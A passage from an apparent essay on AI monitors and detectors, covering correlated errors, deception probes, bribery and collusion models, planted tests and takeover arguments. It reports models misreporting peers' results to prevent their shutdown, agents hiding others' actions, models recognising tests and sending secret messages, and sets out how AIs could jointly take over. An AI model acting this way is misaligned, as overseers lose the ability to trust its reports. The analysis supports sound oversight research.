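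A detector that sees only the ledger may notice two entries for 4,200 euros from one supplier, but it needs the invoices or the bank statement to tell a duplicate from two genuine purchases. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that when OpenAI's code-review model saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and the ability to run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32 per cent of developers blamed incorrect AI comments on a lack of unwritten project knowledge, and 28 per cent on code or documentation outside the change under review.

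A reviewer can be independent in several ways. It may start in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work. It may also have no memory of earlier reviews, answer to someone other than the worker, or run on a different model. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested several of these on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted errors, using a score that rewards finding the errors and penalises false alarms. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 per cent, which is not significantly better than the 27.1 per cent for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7 per cent.

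Changing the reviewing model had a larger effect. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song found that two reviews by the model that wrote the material caught 42.7 per cent of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model caught 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model did no better than the original.

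A correct finding is useless if nobody reads it. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 review comments by three AI tools on open-source projects. People marked 72.9 per cent of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2 per cent of Cursor's and 54.8 per cent of Codex's. Of the 15,652 comments that stayed open, only 1,056 got any reply. An unanswered comment might be wrong, already dealt with, or the only warning of a serious fault, and the record doesn't show which. In a sample of 470 discussions with replies, developers had accepted the comment in 114 without marking it resolved, and in 112 they explained that they had written the code that way on purpose.

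Many AI reviewers also lack the power to stop work. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 code changes proposed by AI agents. Where AI tools were the only reviewers, they left comments but never approved a change or formally requested another version. Projects adopted 45.2 per cent of these changes, compared with 68.4 per cent of those on which only people had commented. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute part of the gap to noisy AI comments, but projects may also have left their less promising changes to AI reviewers. In the accounts team, a detector with the power to stop work could freeze a suspicious payment until the supervisor answered its objection.

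### A writing office with two checkers

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a system that meets most of these requirements. The Perseverance Composition Engine writes documents, and its central agents work in a loop:

1. The Composer drafts a text from a set of source documents.
2. The Corroborator compares the draft's claims with the sources. If it finds an unsupported claim, it classes the draft as "fabricated" and sends it back with an explanation.
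3. The Critic reads drafts that pass, along with the assignment but without the sources. It judges the argument and gives a score from 0 to 100.
4. If the score is below 85, the draft returns to the Composer with the comments from every round so far.

Four other agents take the user's request, route the work, maintain the archive and shorten long message histories.

The Critic isn't given the sources because a reader who knows that good evidence exists may find an argument convincing even when the text leaves that evidence out. A human reviewer might look up the sources anyway, but the Critic can't, because its software has no function for opening them.

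The two checkers have different aims, and the office has no formula for weighing one aim against the other. A draft must satisfy both, much as Simon's satisficing company requires its accounts to be both punctual and accurate. The office therefore needs no common scale for evidence and argument, at least as long as some draft can pass both tests.

The agents took on 474 small tasks and completed 327 (69 per cent). Another 86 failed, users or the system abandoned 60, and one was still running when Waites counted. Projects took 4.3 rounds on average. The Corroborator reviewed 733 drafts and classed 381 (52 per cent) as fabricated.

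A single unsupported claim was enough for that verdict, and "unsupported" meant only that the supplied sources did not back it up. When the system wrote about its own design, the Corroborator rejected six projects in a row, partly for describing features that the documentation didn't cover, even where those features existed. Nobody independently checked how many of the 733 verdicts were right. Waites takes the nearly even split as a sign that the Corroborator was telling good drafts from bad, but choosing verdicts at random would also produce a nearly even split.

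In 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's quality rating rose by about 25 points between the first and last draft. But the Critic also decided when a draft was good enough, so projects tended to end after a high score, which explains some of the increase.

### The task that could not be done

One assignment was to write a literature review covering the main themes, authors and theories of a field. The only source was the raw transcript of a partly failed search, which listed titles, names and snippets, so an honest review was impossible.

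| Round | What the Composer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes and theoretical frameworks | Corroborator rejected it |
| 2 | Pointed out the mismatch and asked for clarification | Corroborator rejected it |
| 3 | Listed the publications as a bibliography | Passed the Corroborator; Critic gave 28 |
| 4 | Refused to invent a review and offered four alternatives | Critic gave 85 |
| 5 | Developed the refusal and suggested how to prevent such mismatches | Critic gave 92 |

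The Composer openly refused without being instructed to. This was its best option because the Corroborator made invention useless and the Critic's low score for the bibliography made a half-measure unattractive. The case shows how agents with separate jobs can produce behaviour that none of them had as a goal.

The outcome also depended heavily on what the Critic valued. The Composer had already been honest in round 2, when it asked for clarification and the Corroborator rejected the request because it contained no text to check. A Critic that valued partial results might have rewarded the bibliography and never seen a refusal. The agents were also drafting a paper on institutional design, so they had theories of the subject at hand and may have recognised what a good institution was supposed to do. Waites mentions an earlier case in which an agent moved towards refusal without such reading,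 but two cases can't separate the possible causes.

Waites ran no controlled comparison, so the study doesn't show that separating the checkers made the office work. A single agent that revised its own work four times might have done as well. All the agents ran on one model family, Claude 4.5, and people supervised the projects throughout. The system drafted the paper from its source code and human notes, while Waites directed and corrected it. The study does show that developers can build such an office and run it cheaply, at 29 cents per completed project.

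### Blind spots that detectors share

Running every role on one model family could matter a great deal. Suppose the accounts team has three problem detectors, each of which catches 80 per cent of faulty entries. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of the faults are invisible to all three, perhaps because the underlying model misunderstands a tax rule. Each detector still catches 80 per cent overall, so it must catch eight-ninths of the visible faults. Together, the three miss

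0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101,

or about 10.1 per cent, almost 13 times as many as before.

| Number of detectors | Missed if misses are independent | Missed if 10% of faults are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Testing each detector separately would not reveal the problem, because each has the same record in both cases. Adding more than two detectors is almost a waste of money.

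Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

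Several studies from 2026 measured what this does to a panel of AI judges. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry roughly as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict less than one. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, though, and people disagreed widely about many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

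*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used more recent models and a task in which the judge picks the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, and the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

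On this task, the greater variety of weaker judges did not make up for their lower accuracy. The three strong models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, and five small open-weight models were right 66 per cent of the time, with a correlation of only 0.20. These figures imply that two strong judges would both be wrong on about 5 per cent of items, and two small ones on about 16 per cent. Mixing strong and small judges increased the amount of independent information, but a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for the three strong models alone.

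Correlations between pairs of detectors also do not determine how many faults a whole panel misses. In the accounts example with invisible faults, any two detectors have a correlation of 0.44. Three detectors with the same individual records and the same correlations could all miss as little as 2.2 per cent of faults or as much as 11.1 per cent, depending on how their misses overlap. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved this in general and measured the shared failures directly. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. To find out how many faults all its detectors miss, a company therefore has to plant known faults and count the ones that none of them catches.

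Voting can't correct an answer that every member of a panel gets wrong, and it can discard one that a single member gets right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

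Some shared errors come from a common habit rather than a lack of ability. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question on which four models all calculated the energy per mole, as chemists usually do, but the expected answer was per gram. Similarly, detectors in an accounts team could all assume that a supplier's prices exclude tax. Asking another model would probably not help, but checking the supplier's contract would.

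The most direct evidence on workers and detectors that share a model comes from OpenAI, whose coding agent and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on a set of known bugs and found that it consistently caught more of them in human code than in code the agent had written. A shared blind spot could explain this, but the bugs left in the agent's code may also have been harder to find.

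### False alarms

A detector can catch every fault by flagging everything, so its catch rate means little without its false alarm rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 invoices are faulty, and each detector catches 80 per cent of the faulty ones but also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. One detector then produces 8 useful alarms and about 50 false ones. With three detectors that err independently, both numbers depend on how many detectors must agree before the team acts.

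| Rule | Faults caught (of 10) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 8.0 | 50 |
| Any one of three | 9.9 | 141 |
| At least two of three | 9.0 | 7 |
| All three | 5.1 | 0.1 |

A rule that two detectors must agree relies on their errors being independent. Detectors that share a misconception will miss the same problems and also confirm each other's false alarms.

Somebody has to check each alarm. In an industrial study of warnings from conventional bug-finding software, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) put the time at about 10 minutes per warning, or 3 minutes when a language model supplied an explanation. At 10 minutes each, the 141 false alarms in the table would take almost 24 hours to check. At some point, people stop spending that time. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, notes that the widely used software project curl permanently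 ended its rewards for reports of security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 per cent.

Trębacz and colleagues treat the decision to raise an alarm as a calculation. If p is the probability that a finding is correct, its expected value is

p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (damage from a false alarm).

Suppose that checking a finding takes 10 minutes and that a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage by making people trust the detector less. A finding that would save 100 minutes is then worth reporting if it is at least 18 per cent likely to be correct, and one that would save 15 minutes if it is at least 80 per cent likely. OpenAI deliberately let its reviewer miss some faults to keep its comments credible, and authors changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the comments. A hospital or a bank might reasonably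 choose a lower threshold, because missed faults do more harm there.

Asking a detector to look again tends to make its results worse. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song let a reviewer question the author and then review the material a second time. It found 3.0 of the five planted errors per document, up from 2.6, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5. Song suggests that a reviewer asked for more faults will invent them once it has found the obvious ones. The false alarm counts are probably somewhat too high, since they include any real errors Song didn't plant, but that wouldn't explain why the second round was so much worse than the first.

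*Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in AI judges, which makes them too lenient. They accept 96 per cent of good answers but catch less than 25 per cent of bad ones, according to figures Agarwal cites. Yet *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models asked whether code met its specification often rejected correct code, and did so more when the prompt also asked for explanations and corrections. The prompt's wording apparently has a large effect on which mistake a detector makes. The same model may therefore be too lenient in one role and too strict in another, so a company has to measure both error rates with the prompt it will use.

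Setting detectors against each other can reduce false alarms. In Agarwal's search for security flaws, some agents argued that a suspected flaw was real while others tried to refute it, often without seeing the first group's reasoning. A model from a different family then criticised the claims that remained. This process eliminated about 79 per cent of some 171 suspected flaws, and several of the rest led to official security advisories. Giving the agents directly opposed tasks was useful because it exposed weak arguments, although a person reviewed the final findings.

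Opposition still failed in the most striking case. More than 80 agents worked on the encryption library OpenSSL, and ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed a flaw that did not exist. Another agent, starting afresh, discovered the error by compiling and testing the software. The reviewers also made the opposite mistake, unanimously rejecting a real flaw in an image-colour library. After the OpenSSL case, Agarwal required a practical test before anyone reported a flaw. An accounts team could adopt the same rule by asking the bank whether a payment went out twice before its detectors vote.

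## Deception detectors and who checks them

A deception detector needs better evidence than a problem detector because a deceptive worker can interfere with the search. A duplicate invoice stays in the ledger while a detector looks for it, but a worker that has invented an invoice can move it, alter the records that would expose it, or try to bribe the detector to stay silent. Since the detector might accept a bribe, the company also needs some reason to believe what it reports.

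### A target that moves

Suppose the accounts team can check only a fifth of all entries, and it checks every entry above 5,000 euros, which make up a fifth of the total. If honest mistakes are equally common at all sizes, the team finds a fifth of them. But a dishonest worker that figures out the rule keeps its false invoices below 5,000 euros, and the team finds none of them.

Checking a random fifth of the entries solves this, since the worker can no longer tell which entries are safe to falsify. If a false invoice earns the worker 100 euros when it goes unnoticed, a penalty above 400 euros makes cheating lose money on average, because the expected gain and loss are equal at 400 (0.2 × 400 = 0.8 × 100). The penalty has to affect the agent's progress toward its goal, which is harder to arrange than fining a person.

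Lying also makes a detector's accuracy harder to measure. A company can plant known mistakes and count how many the detector misses, but if it plants lies, it learns only about the kinds of lie its staff thought of. A good record against last year's frauds may also mean little, because workers that keep cheating will have switched to methods the detector misses.

A false entry isn't necessarily a lie, either, since the worker may have misread a blurred document. Telling the difference requires knowing what information the worker had when it made the entry. AI agents provide a source of evidence for this that human auditors lack, because a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it writes. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations behind honest answers from those behind dishonest ones.

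Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested such probes on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The model's deceptions included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on tests. When the threshold was set so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of ordinary, unrelated conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers.

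If 10 of 10,000 ledger entries were lies, a probe with those error rates would raise about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Checking 110 entries is much less work than checking 10,000, but an alarm alone would not justify punishing a worker. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought their probes were not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

*Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of lies told by four open-weight models, was harder for existing detectors. They consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could identify from the conversation alone, which are also the ones a company would most want a detector to catch. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, so a company could use one on its own agents but probably not on a supplier's.

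### The price of silence

So far we have assumed that the detector is honest. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper published in a journal the following year, the economist Jean Tirole examined what happens when the detector is dishonest. His model became the starting point for later work on corrupt supervision. It describes a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer who inspects a sample and reports to the owner.

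If the owner can see every payment between the two, a fixed wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, since lying earns nothing. If the two can hide payments, they do best by underreporting faulty parts and sharing the gain. In the simplest version, where the owner sees only that parts have arrived, no wage would make the engineer's reports useful. The hidden payments need not be money. Tirole cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting office and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers and told managers little about their workshops.

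Later versions of the model give a simple rule for how large a reward must be to protect a report. *Redundant Bureaucracy or Efficient Supervision* (Xiong, 2022), a term paper on organisations with several supervisors, sets out the standard case, in which a supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it.

Suppose our company hires a contractor's agent to clean up old ledgers. A difficult ledger costs the contractor 200 euros and an easy one 100, and only the contractor knows which is which. The company pays 200 for every ledger, because otherwise the difficult ones wouldn't get done. It then adds a detector, which sometimes finds proof that a ledger was easy, and pays only 100 when it does.

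Let G be what the worker loses if the detector reports, here 100 euros. The worker would give up to 100 euros to keep the proof hidden. But bribes are inefficient. The worker might offer computing time that costs it 100 euros but is worth only 60 to the detector. If k is the share of a bribe's value that reaches the detector, here 0.6, the most that the detector can gain by keeping quiet is kG. The report is therefore safe if

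reward ≥ kG = 0.6 × 100 = 60 euros.

The model assumes that a detector reports when the two sums are equal. For each ledger that the detector proves to be easy, the company now pays the contractor 100 euros and the detector 60, which saves the company 40 euros. If half the ledgers are easy and the detector finds proof for 80 per cent of those, the average saving is 16 euros per ledger. A detector that was honest without a reward would save an average of 40 euros per ledger. The possibility of bribery costs the company the difference, 24 euros per ledger, even though nobody pays a bribe.

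| Share of a bribe that gets through (k) | Reward needed | Saving per proven easy ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 |

The table's results are worrying for AI agents. Bribing a person usually wastes a lot of value, because cash is risky to hand over and favours are clumsy. Two agents that run on the same computing credits could transfer them with almost no loss, so k would be close to 1 and the detector would hardly be worth having. The company can keep k low by ensuring that the detector has no use for resources a worker could supply.

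Tirole's own remedies concern how long people work together. People who do so for years can enforce secret deals more easily, because they can return favours and punish broken promises. He thought this helped explain why organisations use outside consultants, move civil servants around and leave middle managers little discretion. AI agents have an advantage here, since a company can start a fresh detector for every batch of invoices at almost no cost.

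### Side effects of paying for reports

Rewarding people for exposing fraud also encourages false accusations. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, give the example of a police officer who catches drivers running red lights. A bonus makes the officer less likely to take money from a guilty driver, but also makes it profitable to threaten an innocent one.

In their model, a corrupt supervisor can suppress evidence in a worker's favour without help but needs the worker's cooperation to forge evidence. Khalil and colleagues conclude that an owner should always prevent extortion but may do better to tolerate some bribery when the supervisor and worker can forge evidence together. A worker pays a bribe after breaking the rules, so the bribe acts as a kind of fine. Extortion also takes money from workers who did nothing wrong, which gives them less reason to behave well.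 This gives the accounts team a reason to pay only for accusations backed by evidence the detector can't control, such as a record straight from the bank. However, Baliga showed in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* that a supervisor can be worth employing even if nobody can verify its reports and everyone involved can collude.

A company might also keep the size of the reward secret. Suppose G is 100 euros and bribes lose nothing in transfer. If everyone knows that the reward is 50 euros, the worker offers slightly more than that, the detector accepts, and the worker keeps almost 50. Now suppose the company draws the reward at random between 0 and 100 euros, so that the average is still 50, and tells only the detector. The worker's best offer is still 50, but the detector accepts it only half the time and reports the fraud otherwise. The worker's expected gain falls to 25.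 Ortner and Chassang (2016), in *Making Corruption Harder*, found that random rewards like these can bring large benefits, though whether they are the best policy depends on what else the two parties hide from each other.

All of this assumes that the detector responds to rewards as a profit-seeking person would, but even people don't always respond that way. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, ran a field experiment with 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education and showed that paying people to report a colleague can make them less likely to do it if they think it wrong to be paid for harming a peer. Language models may have picked up some of this attitude from human writing, which contains plenty of contempt for informers. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that operate at great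 speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

### When no bribe is needed

The detector in Tirole's model cares only about its own income. It is easy to see what changes if it also cares about the worker. Suppose that each euro the worker loses feels to the detector like a loss of s euros of its own. Keeping quiet is then worth sG to the detector without any bribe, and the reward has to be at least

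the larger of kG and sG.

With G = 100, k = 0.6 and s = 0.8, the reward rises from 60 to 80 euros. If the worker and detector share a goal completely (s = 1), the reward is 100 euros and the detector saves the company nothing. No payment takes place either, so an auditor has none to find. If the shared goal is something the company can't offer, such as keeping a particular model in use, a larger reward may not help at all.

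Some evidence suggests that language models behave this way. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that models sometimes misreported another model's results when an honest report would have led to that model's shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect it. Some agents in the security incidents of 2026 also kept quiet about what other agents were doing.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes contacted regulators on its own initiative if it found evidence of serious fraud and its instructions told it to act boldly. But the wrongdoers in those tests were people, and the instruction to act boldly mattered a good deal. A company that wants to know whether its detector would report another agent has to test that directly, with the models, instructions and consequences it will use in practice.

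### Who guards the guardians

An obvious way to check a deception detector is to add a second one, but the second then needs checking too. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guardians, and economists have given several conflicting answers.

Xiong found that a second level of detection can pay for itself. Suppose the second detector has a 50 per cent chance of discovering that the first took a bribe, in which case the first loses the money. A 60-euro bribe is then worth 30 euros on average, so a reward of 30 euros is enough to keep the first detector honest. The second detector needs a reward too, but its size is limited because any bribe to the second detector has to change hands twice, and only 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36 of the worker's original 100 euros would arrive. On Xiong's figures, the second level is worthwhile only if the first is good enough at finding proof, and a third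 level is never worthwhile.

In the same model, adding a second detector always helps. With the earlier numbers, it finds proof for 80 per cent of the easy ledgers that the first one missed, which saves another 3.20 euros per ledger. The calculation assumes that the two detectors find proof independently, which we have seen is a poor assumption for similar language models.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, is much more pessimistic. He considered a chain of guardians who have no ethical motives and can each make a corrupt deal with the next. He concluded that monitoring is impossible if rewards and punishments are limited in size, so the answer to Juvenal's question is "no one". The assumption about motives is very strong. A chain with one honest guardian might work, which is a reason to care about aligning individual agents even in a system full of checks.

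The economist David Rahman found a way to avoid the chain. His paper *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposed a contract that makes the monitor responsible for the quality of its own monitoring. The 2010 version begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and employs Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If Ann pays Bob a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without looking, and if she pays it for finding none, he will report none. If she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count the money either.

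In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know what to report unless he counts the money.

Suppose that checking a batch takes the deception detector in the accounts team 1 euro's worth of effort, and that the company plants a false invoice in one batch out of 20. The company pays the detector 20 euros for reporting a planted invoice and about 1.05 euros for correctly passing a batch without one.

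| What the detector does | Average pay | Effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports truthfully | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes everything unread | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects everything unread | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At these prices, the detector just breaks even by checking. If the company doubles both payments, checking earns 3 euros and the shortcuts earn 2. The company can plant false invoices less often, but then it has to pay more for each one the detector finds. With one planted invoice per thousand batches, the reward has to be at least 1,000 euros.

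Covert tests of this kind are common. Rahman mentions airport scanners that sometimes show screeners an image of a bomb, police departments that drop wallets full of marked money near their own officers, and online platforms that mix pictures of known quality into the ones workers are paid to judge. AI agents should be even easier to test, since a company can insert a false invoice, record the detector's answer and remove the invoice before any money moves.

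However, Bob's contract pays him only for reporting thefts that Ann arranged. If a waiter steals something, Bob gets nothing for reporting it, and he does so only because he can't tell a real theft from one of Ann's tests. A detector that can recognise a test could report all the planted frauds and ignore the real ones, and language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. The company would need to make its planted invoices very realistic, and should also pay the detector for reporting any fraud that the bank's records later confirm.

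The test also fails if someone tells the monitor about it. In a second example, Rahman describes an owner who occasionally tells a worker, Friday, to do nothing, to see whether the monitor, Robinson, will notice. If Friday tells Robinson what his instructions were, neither has to make any effort. Ann avoids this problem by taking the money herself. The company can avoid it by planting the invoice after the worker has finished, so the worker has nothing to reveal.

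Somebody still has to do Ann's job, which requires knowing where the tests are, wanting the truth and keeping promises about pay. Rahman shows that neither Robinson nor Friday could do it. If Robinson owned the business, he would have to pay Friday's wages himself, so he would never confirm that Friday had worked. A company can give the job to a person, but a society of AI agents with no owner would have to find a member with no stake in the answer.

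### Drexler's conditions for breaking up collusion

In these models, collusion is a danger whenever two parties would gain from it. Eric Drexler argues that a system's designers can make it very hard. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) describes an "agency architecture" for large tasks, in which several AI models compete to propose plans and criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from other AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the steps within a budget and a schedule, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people. The combined system could have superhuman abilities, much as a large company does, without any part of it being a single superintelligent agent.

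This works only if the critics and monitors do not conspire with the systems they judge. Drexler lists six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it, shown in the first two columns of the table. The third column applies them to an accounts team whose agents are all copies of one model.

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents | Extra copies are cheap, but if they all decide alike, they add little |
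| Collusion works even if some refuse | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | One report can be enough to freeze a payment, but all the copies may keep quiet |
| Similar agents | Agents with different histories and opposed aims | The company can vary the instructions, but the training is the same |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | The company can cut the channels, but copies may agree without any |
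| Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, little to observe | The company can start each copy afresh, unless shared files preserve the history |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | Agents don't know them | A copy that knows it faces a copy can predict the other's reasoning |

Drexler points out that the conditions in the second column are often good engineering anyway. A company that wants reliable answers will use several different systems, add critics to check their answers, limit the connections between the systems, and run the same fixed model on each new problem with no memory of the last. Resisting collusion therefore may not take much extra effort.

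Copies of one model fail the similarity condition, which also undermines the first two conditions. As with shared blind spots, ten detectors that all decide alike are no better than one. If each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting a fraud it has detected, the chance that none of the ten reports it is about 3 per cent if they decide independently, but 70 per cent if they decide alike.

Copies can also weaken the rivalry that a company might count on. Suppose two detectors have found proof against a worker, who offers each a bribe worth 30 euros for silence. The company expects the detectors to race each other, so it pays 60 euros to a detector that reports alone and 20 euros to each if both report. The table shows what one detector gets.

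| | The other keeps quiet | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 30 | 0 |
| Report | 60 | 20 |

If each detector treats the other's choice as fixed, both should report, because reporting earns 60 euros instead of 30 if the other stays silent, and 20 instead of 0 if the other reports. This is a prisoner's dilemma that works in the company's favour. But two copies that get the same prompt and the same evidence will tend to choose the same action. A detector that takes this into account compares only the 30 euros it gets if both stay silent with the 20 it gets if both report, so it stays silent. The copies don't need to communicate to do this, just as agents in the naming game all chose the letter A before they had any contact. Paying each detector more than 30 euros even when both report would remove the incentive to stay silent, so a company that uses copies shouldn't rely on competition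 to keep its rewards low.

Giving the copies opposed goals is a more promising remedy. If the company scores one copy on hiding false invoices and another on finding them, neither gains by cooperating on that task. But different instructions may not change their goals outside it, just as two lawyers from the same firm could argue opposite sides of a practice case and still agree about the firm's fees.

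The conditions on communication and memory depend least on which agents are involved, and a company can control both. But in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, agents used a shared store that nobody had told them was shared, which suggests that a channel can easily stay open by accident. Drexler also developed his argument mainly for systems that answer questions. An accounts agent that works for hours, sees the results of its actions and reads files left by others can collude much more easily than such systems.

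### The objection that capable AIs would cooperate anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think building superintelligent AI would probably end in human extinction, reject the whole approach. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs "smart enough to matter" would probably collude.

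Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in rival factions, and the children reward anyone who informs on a plot from a chest of treasure. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves. In Tirole's model, a reward of kG protects a report only while the company controls the money, and G may be enormous. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that if people use untrustworthy AIs to help build a superintelligence loyal to humanity, the AIs would try especially hard to work together just before the project succeeded, because its success would end their last chance to take control.

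They also see a dilemma in choosing the monitors, because a monitor has to be clever enough to understand the tricks of the system it watches, but one that clever might betray people too. They add that current models can already send each other secret messages, even when trained separately. If a monitor catches an AI cheating, people still have to know what to do next.

Different goals alone don't protect us from collusion between AI systems. Suppose two systems each want to use the world's resources for an unrelated purpose. Each assigns a value of 1 to getting everything, 0 to the other getting everything, and 0.1 to the small share it can expect while people are in charge. If they take over together and toss a coin for who gets everything, each expects 0.5, so both prefer to cooperate. The gain disappears only if their goals are nearly opposite. If each system values the other's victory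 at −1 and human control at 0, the coin toss is worth 0, which is no better than leaving people in charge.

Drexler replies that this picture assumes the wrong kind of system, because a model that assesses a single plan, keeps no memory and has no further use for the world's resources would have no reason to join a coalition. He also thinks the claim that collusion is inevitable needs an argument, since designers control what each system knows and which other systems it can contact. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether systems with such limited aims can do the work that people need. They can almost certainly check invoices, but it is much less clear whether they can run a company for a year or design safe successors, because agents that pursue goals over long periods and learn from results are useful for those jobs.

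The city of sociopaths is a good argument against relying on rewards alone once AI systems can seize those rewards. It is weaker for a company's agents today, which can't seize the payroll, though they could still hide a fraud. The argument is compatible with using monitors, as long as they aren't treated as a substitute for trustworthy agents.

### Mutual monitoring inside an AI society

Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AI researcher, accepts that no one can perfectly monitor advanced AI, but he thinks AI systems should monitor one another because people are too slow. If thousands of agents trade and negotiate in real time, harmful behaviour could spread in seconds, and only other agents can react at that speed.

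He compares the arrangement to an immune system. The body can't predict the next virus, and its defences often fail, but a person without them would soon die. Similarly, agents in a network would watch each other's behaviour rather than try to predict which of them will go wrong. When enough of them flagged the same agent, the network would slow it down, isolate it or shut it off. A monitor wouldn't have to be cleverer than the agent it watches, because deceiving many observers at once is harder than deceiving one. Other agents would also watch the monitors, in case one became dishonest.

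A rough calculation suggests that a network of weak monitors can catch most offenders but may also isolate many innocent agents. Suppose 20 agents watch each member of a society of 1,000, and the network isolates anyone whom at least three of them flag. If each monitor has a 30 per cent chance of noticing misbehaviour, the network catches about 96 per cent of offenders. But if each monitor also has a 5 per cent chance of flagging an innocent agent, the network isolates about 75 innocent members in every round. The immune system makes a similar error in autoimmune disease, when it attacks the body's own healthy tissue. These figures assume that the monitors judge independently, and Yamakawa makes his claim only to the extent that they do.

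Mutual monitoring doesn't solve the problem of who guards the guardians. The economist Leonid Hurwicz once suggested arranging the guards in a circle, in which B watches A, C watches B, and A watches C. Everyone has a guard, but each member also has some power over its own guard, so they can easily agree to leave one another alone. Such a deal is harder to make in a dense network because more members have to join, provided they don't all think alike.

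Yamakawa expects AI agents to have less reason to cheat than living things do, because they can copy information with almost no effort and share knowledge without losing it. That seems too hopeful for agents that compete for processors, money or a server slot, none of which they can copy. He also wants standards of good behaviour to come from the agents' common interest in a stable society rather than from rules people impose, which he thinks would become less effective as human influence fades.

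That proposal raises the problem of the criminal gang again, since a gang also watches its members closely and punishes whoever threatens its stability. Yamakawa acknowledges that a body's immune system clearly serves the body, while it is an open question whom an AI society's immune system would serve. If the members' shared interest were the only standard, the network might well classify an agent that reports a fraud to the company as misbehaving.

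## Prices, rules and sanctions

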